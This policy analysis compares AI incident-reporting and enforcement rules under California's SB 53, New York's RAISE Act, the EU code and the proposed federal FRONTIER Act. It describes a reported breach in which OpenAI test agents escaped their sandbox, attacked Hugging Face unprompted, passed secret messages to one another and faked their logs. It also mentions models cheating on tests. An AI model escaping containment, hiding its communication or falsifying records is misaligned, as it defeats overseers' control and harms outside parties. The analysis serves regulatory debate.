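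| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents, sorted by type of harm |
| First report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights |
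| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
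| Public information | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No duty to publish the reports |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as its length. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that is still investigating might argue that it has not yet discovered anything that meets the definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company in New York therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion.

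The 24-hour rule has a gap in both states because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. Suppose a model escaped its developer's control and began interfering with hospital equipment, but a nurse noticed before any patient suffered. SB 53 would require the developer to alert the police only if the model had also deceived it in the way the fourth kind describes. A 24-hour deadline would be useful here, even though any sensible company would call anyway and other laws might require it to.

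### What a report contains and who reads it

An American report can be very short. It must give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that later learns more may amend the report but does not have to.

The EU code requires much more. The first report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it can leave gaps as long as it records the reason. The final report must also analyze the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and describe any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as near misses. Signatories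 must also look for incidents themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), this includes following press reports, research papers and incident databases, and giving users and other developers a clear way to report problems.

In California, developers and the public can file reports through a confidential portal run by the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Officials must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review those from the public. The office or the attorney general can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after seriously considering trade secrets and security. New York's office has similar discretion and must consider informing the attorney general. In Illinois, developers will report to the emergency management agency and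 the attorney general at the same time, within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws. The public will instead get a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, and California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Anonymity will be hard to maintain because there are so few frontier developers. If only one incident occurred in a year, a detailed description would probably identify the company, so officials have a reason to publish very little.

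Both states may also let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, but California would not, so California officials could stop receiving direct reports of incidents at companies based in their state.

### How California narrowed its definition

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed a version of the bill that had the same four kinds of incident, but with fewer conditions. That version covered any unauthorised access to model weights, whether or not anyone was harmed, and loss of control that injured people or damaged "rights in money or property". It also covered any model that deceived its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

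The legislature then limited the first two to events that cause death or bodily injury, and required materially increased catastrophic risk for the third. The change to the rule on weights is especially hard to defend. The July draft would have required a developer to report the theft of its best model's weights. The enacted law requires a report only once the theft has resulted in death, injury or a catastrophe. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer may be unable to connect the model to the harm.

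The enacted law broadened the draft's definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Two other changes narrowed it. The harm must now come from a single incident, whereas the draft also counted harm from a connected scheme. The law also excludes cyberattacks in which a model merely assisted a human attacker, which the draft had counted, and includes a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

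In July, the committee also secured an amendment that would have required developers to report before any harm occurred. A developer would have had to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds that the developer had set for itself. This might have covered events such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. The enacted law does not include this duty.

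In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrower incident definitions among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The bill's opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. The committee did not record who asked for each change.

### The breach

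Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without ordinary internet access. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help with the test. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, before OpenAI had connected it to the test.

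OpenAI later allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

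At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) still considered all three together because the definition is the same in each. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

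Three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out, because they require injury, death or catastrophic damage. That leaves deception, which has three elements.

One requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about this in July because the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to complete the task. The later finding that agents faked parts of their logs makes deception much easier to establish. That finding came after Snow's statement at the hearing.

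The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED was wrong to report that the statute expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met, which seems right, because a broader exclusion would let a developer avoid reporting almost anything a model did during testing.

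Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They also pointed out that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the potential consequences of agents' actions, so a loose reading would cover nearly everything.

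One could reasonably argue the opposite, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. The harm fell short of the required scale, but this part of the definition concerns risk, which can rise before anyone is hurt. The breach provided evidence that the models could attack an outsider and would do so without instructions. OpenAI could reply that it had removed the usual filters, so the breach shows little about the products it sells. The concern about its own tests would remain, because it may need to remove the filters again for them.

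Snow's conclusion was therefore defensible on 10 August, but the case for it became weaker once the researchers reported the faked logs.

The July 2025 draft would probably have given a clearer answer.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Probably not met; the agents seem to have wanted information about the test, not weights | Not met; no death or injury |
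| Catastrophic harm | Not met | Not met |
| Loss of control | Probably met, if Hugging Face's losses count as damage to rights in money or property | Not met; no death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Probably met, given the faked logs | Disputed; must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

OpenAI knew of its agents' role by 21 July, so under the draft it would have had to report by 5 August. The report might have added little to public knowledge, because OpenAI had already announced the breach and the state would have received only a short statement in confidence.

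A wider definition would matter more for incidents that companies do not announce. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and SB 53 did not cover it. If the company had recognised it at the time and had a duty to report it, officials could have asked about its testing several weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face.

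Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach because the bill had several triggers. He has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would have required developers to report a wider set of events than SB 53 does.

### Whether the European duty applied

OpenAI probably had to report the breach in Europe. The duty already existed in July, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

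The code's five-day reporting category covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if no one dies. If OpenAI knew the facts on 21 July, its first report was due by 26 July, a week before enforcement began. If the incident was still unresolved, an update would have been due four weeks later, on 23 August, after enforcement began.

The case for a report is much stronger in Europe than in California. The European case is still open to some doubt, because one of the models was not yet on the market, the agents escaped from an internal test, and OpenAI could dispute whether the breach was serious enough. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released, and act legal notes that the reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, not only at deployment.

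It is unclear whether OpenAI filed an incident report. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities could include the AI Office, but the spokesperson did not name it, and neither OpenAI nor the Office has to publish such a report.

A full European report would have been far more useful than a Californian one. Arnold and Llerena list questions that officials would need to ask after such a breach, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how OpenAI detected the problem, whether there had been earlier warnings and how it planned to restart testing safely. The code requires companies to report the chain of events and analyse the causes, which would cover several of these questions, while California's form would cover almost none unless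 the company volunteered more.

### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Governor Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor the models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

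The breach fell outside SB 53's present reporting duty because the law defines an incident narrowly. The request slightly misidentifies this problem, since SB 53 already requires reports about unreleased models that have passed the compute threshold, and the reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. A rule on monitoring would still help, because a developer cannot report what it hasn't noticed, and Hugging Face noticed this attack first.

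OpenAI's proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but it leaves out other serious events. The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Although that model got past OpenAI's own controls, the definition would cover the incident only if the model also threatened someone else's confidential information. The definition also would not cover the theft of OpenAI's weights by a human.

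Some observers suspected that the request would mainly burden OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, said that monitoring would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom a year earlier, warning that young companies often could not absorb compliance costs that large firms could. It now says that improving its own testing and training security has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

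The suspicion is reasonable, but the legislature could address much of it by limiting the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, which would exempt start-ups with small models. The objection is stronger for a well-funded newcomer approaching the $500 million revenue threshold, though such a company can also build models capable of this kind of damage. Kimura himself accepted that the rules might both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

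The request came in the final days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web, citing Politico, said it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes through in time. Mission Local's September account mentions no amendment and still treats the breach as outside the law. Early that month, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called for AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with independent verification. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the lawmakers did not see the pact as a replacement for legislation, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

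Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but this is only partly true of incident reporting. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This annual review does not have to cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which is the one that mattered in July. New York's office must produce a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to any part of the RAISE Act, but the first is not due until 2028.

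### How much companies should have to report

The main argument for a wider definition is that officials need information before they can judge how dangerous an incident was. Under SB 53, a developer must decide whether a model's deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe before it has any duty to tell the state. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to help answer that question. They also point out that even without an AI law, officials would hear about an event that killed dozens of people.

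The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 noted that governments collect reports of near misses and equipment malfunctions in other fields, as well as reports of actual injuries. It expected that a similar system for AI would help companies and regulators coordinate their response to hazards.

However, a law that required a report every time a model misbehaved would be unworkable. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, as Arnold and Llerena mention. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a week and models cheat in 1% of them:

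10,000 × 0.01 = 100

That would be 100 reports a week, or 5,200 a year, from one company. Officials would soon stop reading them closely, and a report of an incident like the Hugging Face breach might sit unread among hundreds about faked screenshots. The developer would also have a reason to test less, since every extra test could create more paperwork.

It makes sense to vary the type of report with the seriousness of the event. A developer could send a brief notice within days whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or someone steals its weights, even if no one is hurt. These events should be rare, and California's current form is short enough that a few unnecessary notices would add little work. Officials could ask for a fuller account if the notice worried them. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for cases where a detailed early report would distract staff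 from containing the problem.

Developers could report lesser failures together, as totals with a few examples. California already receives summaries of internal-use risk from large developers every three months, and these could include the totals. A developer might report that its models tried to leave their sandbox 40 times in a quarter, succeeded three times, and never reached an outside system. A rise to 30 successful attempts in the next quarter would be a useful warning even if nobody had been harmed.

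Incident totals are easy to misread because a company that looks harder will find more. Ten escapes at a company that monitors every test may be less worrying than none at a company that checks a few. Arnold and Llerena therefore argue for minimum requirements on risk assessment, so that companies cannot shorten their reports by investigating less. Developers would also need to state how many tests they ran and how closely they monitored them.

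Keeping incident reports confidential makes wider reporting easier for companies to accept, but limits what others can learn. A description of how a model escaped could help an attacker or a competitor, which is a good reason not to publish it in full. But an emergency office would prevent little harm by keeping a useful report to itself. Other developers may use similar sandboxes, and the companies whose software the model exploited need to know quickly. Arnold and Llerena recommend that governments be able to warn vulnerable companies and share reports with federal authorities and close allies.

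## Who checks compliance and what they can do

Of the authorities that now enforce these duties, only the European Commission can take a model off the market. California's attorney general can sue for money after a developer breaks the law, and New York's will be able to do the same from 1 January 2027.

### Fines in California and New York

Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists four violations for which a large frontier developer can be fined: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own safety framework. The fine for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

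SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report or to report an incident.

SB 53 does not let the attorney general test models, which makes reports from employees especially important. An employee who is punished for speaking up can sue the company, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that the court can award only an injunction and legal fees. The legislature also removed contractors from the protected group, although a contractor who tests models may know as much about their dangers as any employee.

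In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act, receive companies' reports and make rules, while the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. PYMNTS expects detailed document reviews because the department has a record of aggressive cybersecurity examinations. It adds that settlements may require companies to change how they operate. That would give New York more day-to-day influence than California has. The amended Act provides only for financial penalties, although PYMNTS also mentions injunctions.

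Either attorney general might seek an injunction under the state's general laws against unlawful business practices. A judge could then, in theory, order a developer to follow its framework before releasing a model. This indirect route would stop a release only if the framework itself forbade it.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate a model itself and demand corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

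Take a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The highest fines for one violation are:

California: $1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005% of revenue

New York, for a repeat violation: $3 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.015%

EU: 3% × $20 billion = $600 million

The company earns California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation in about 26 minutes and the European maximum of $600 million in about 11 days. California would need to prove 600 separate violations to match the European maximum, and SB 53 does not specify whether a breach lasting 100 days counts as one violation or 100.

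Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and bad publicity may cost a company more than a fine. Still, the Commission is willing to impose large penalties on American technology companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

If officials learn of a danger early enough, the Commission can try to restrict a model before it goes on sale. Otherwise it must withdraw the model from customers already using it.

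### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. As a precaution, it treated the model as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53. The group argued that, at the High level, the framework required safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

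OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested that this model did not. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official outcome seems to have been made public by December 2026.

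A court could settle what the framework meant. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not violations of a framework, so a sincere misreading would not automatically excuse OpenAI. Proving that the model could work independently for long periods would be harder, because the state would need its own tests or good reason to doubt OpenAI's. The Midas Project had to argue from public documents.

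Even if the state won clearly, OpenAI might have to pay only $1 million, and it could then rewrite the disputed passage to match its own reading. But other developers would at least learn from a judgment that courts will interpret their frameworks, and that they cannot count on vague wording to protect them.

### The Commission's first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.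 The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office about compliance.

A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If its answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Etailment, citing the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments because it does not want to rely only on what providers tell it. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

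The Commission sharpened its language after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), it was new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

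A month later, on 11 October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies and noted that a request does not in itself establish a violation. It said the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety, but Mondaq gives that number for the set on training data and copyright. The Commission does not seem to have announced a breach or a fine by early December.

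The Commission has made a modest but visible start. Within a month of gaining its powers, it had required answers from developers that had not volunteered them. California may also have made inquiries, but none are publicly known.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

An outside auditor could have helped with the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by examining the test results and saying whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit of this kind every year from 2028.

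The Illinois auditor judges whether a developer has complied with its own framework. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes 80% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and the developer releases, without those safeguards, a model that completes 70%. The auditor should find that the developer complied, even if most experts would have wanted the safeguards at 50%. The audit can identify breaches of the framework and badly run tests, but it cannot correct a lax threshold.

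Governor Newsom signed two Californian bills on outside checks in September 2026. They had quite different purposes when the legislature considered them in 2025. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and set rules for their independence. It did not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, or specify whether an auditor should assess a model's safety or the developer's compliance.

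The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. These organisations would have judged whether a developer had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers whose certified models caused harm would have had some protection in court. This might attract careful companies, but a developer with a weak safety record could choose not to take part.

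### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require both kinds of check. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes greater duties on larger developers.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The definition would cover some companies whose revenue is too low to count as large under the state laws. A large developer would have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of whether it had "substantially complied". The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result.

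That audit resembles the Illinois one, except that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not always pass by promising very little. The safety benefit would depend on the rules the Under Secretary wrote.

A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. In the example above, the organisation could conclude that the 80% threshold was too high. It would examine models the developer used only internally as well as those it sold, and would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.

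King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, supports this design because the verifiers could adapt their methods as the technology changed, whereas detailed technical standards in a statute would soon be out of date. But the bill does give the verifiers a general test, and it is an odd one. Risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage:

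0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

The model would pass easily if its expected benefits were worth $10 billion, even if the developer had refused a $1 million safeguard that would have halved the risk. A better test would also require the developer to have taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

The government would license verifiers rather than models. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. That would give it a reason to be strict, but it would also have a reason to be lenient, because so few companies are large enough to need a verifier that losing one as a customer could seriously harm its business.

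A verifier could not veto a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

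No state law now in force gives officials this power. With it, the federal government could stop a release before anyone was harmed. But the government would have to make a case against the model, so if the evidence were unclear, the developer could still release it.

It is unclear how strong the case for an order would have to be. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, a model could pose a "present" risk even if no disaster were close. But a court might well give more weight to the word "imminent", particularly if an order threatened a company's main product.

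The fines are also much higher than under state laws. A developer that broke the reporting or verification rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

The bill would also widen incident reporting by requiring developers to report unauthorised access to model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was injured. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach.

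| Law or bill | Outside checker | What the checker judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor, every year | Compliance with the developer's framework | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors enrolled with the state | Neither, in the 2025 version; it regulated the auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Approved private organisations | Safety, in the 2025 version | Signed in September 2026 |
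| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Independent auditor, every year | Compliance with the developer's framework | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Licensed verification organisation, reporting at least every six months | Whether the framework and safeguards reduce the risk enough | Proposed |

### Whether the federal bill would replace the state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws too. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at.

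Companies want one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that conflicting state requirements would be especially expensive for small businesses. This argument is weaker for frontier laws, which apply to very few companies and already share much of their wording. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to adopt the strongest state protections instead of removing them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That bar came from a June draft, and the summary of H.R. 9925 does not include it.

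Trahan has since moved closer to Butler's position. On 19 November she released an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that the revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

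H.R. 9925 had not become law by early December. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a co-sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its supporters will need to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but any bill will still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

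Under Trahan's revision, the current state laws might still lose much of their force. The July bill's rule on incident reports, for example, is stricter than California's in both deadline and scope. The states would mainly keep the freedom to pass stricter laws later. Even then, it could be difficult to compare a state law with the federal one. A state law that required reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had died, would be stricter on timing and weaker on scope. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law was "more protective". Unless Congress answers that in the final text, developers and states will probably have to litigate it.

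## Whether arguments about surprise caused the change

If the revised surprise argument persuaded legislators to replace bans with continuing duties, the people who dropped the bans should have cited it, and the new laws should address post-training, scaffolding and inference compute. The EU code addresses all three, but there was no ban for it to replace. In California and New York, the public documents contain no sign that anyone dropped a ban for this reason.

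### The veto of SB 1047

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. They were based on the computing power and money spent on training, so he thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any rules had to "keep pace with the technology itself" and draw on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably a study of how models were improving and where that was leading.

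This partly resembles the surprise arguments, since it allows that danger may come from an unexpected source. But Newsom doesn't mention post-training, tools or inference compute in the message, even though OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in the same month. He also doesn't criticise the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". Taken at face value, his main objection was a reason to cover more models.

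In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener said that, according to the message, the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. He also rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in evidence. Wiener was not neutral, since he wrote the bill, but the two complaints are in tension.

The law Newsom signed a year later, SB 53, provides one test of his stated reasons. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it still leaves out the smaller, specialised models that he said might be just as dangerous. It also exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its heavier duties, even if they train large models. A start-up that spent $150 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations could qualify for this exemption, though SB 1047 would have applied to it in full, including the ban and the yearly audit. SB 53 also gives no more weight than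 SB 1047 did to whether customers use a model in high-risk settings.

SB 53 is not much better at keeping pace with the technology. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation every year. Under the final law, a state agency can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. This may matter less than it seems, because California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could probably update the law when necessary, as Americans for Responsible Innovation point out. Still, the law Newsom signed lacks one of the features of SB 1047 that best fitted his demand for adaptability, an agency with power to change the thresholds.

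### What the California Report recommended

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that leading researchers would carry out the analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI* noted. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, reviewed the draft, so someone who knew the original surprise argument well had a chance to comment.

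Bommasani and colleagues included a short section on what had changed since the veto. They wrote that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 had improved by using more inference compute, and that AI agents could now carry out tasks with little supervision. They also described "concerning capability jumps" in developers' own reports. For example, Google had found that its Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. New evidence suggested that models could often tell when someone was testing them, so tests might underestimate the danger.

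Bommasani and colleagues applied much of the revised surprise argument to the question of which developers a law should cover. They advised against relying on training compute alone, partly because developers were shifting computing power from training to inference. Compute could still serve as a simple first filter to identify companies that deserved a closer look. They also cautioned against general measures of company size, since small companies such as DeepSeek could build influential and possibly risky models.

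The legislature did more or less what they had advised against. SB 53 defines a frontier model by training compute alone, then uses revenue, a general measure of size, to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

Their case for disclosure rests instead on an "evidence dilemma", an idea they borrowed from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt useless measures, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues proposed to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence through public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports. Surprise plays some part in this, because incident reports can alert officials to harms nobody had thought to list in advance.

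But their main historical examples are about concealment. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused cancer and paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company stressed uncertainty in public. In both cases, a disclosure law could have forced a company to reveal a danger it already understood. The surprise arguments concern dangers the company hasn't discovered either, so it can't disclose them.

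The California Report accounts for SB 53's reliance on disclosure much better than it accounts for the ban's disappearance. It took no position on any bill, and its reasoning doesn't require a state to choose between disclosure and a ban. It called transparency alone insufficient and recommended that outsiders check companies' claims. The committee's proposal for annual audits followed this advice.

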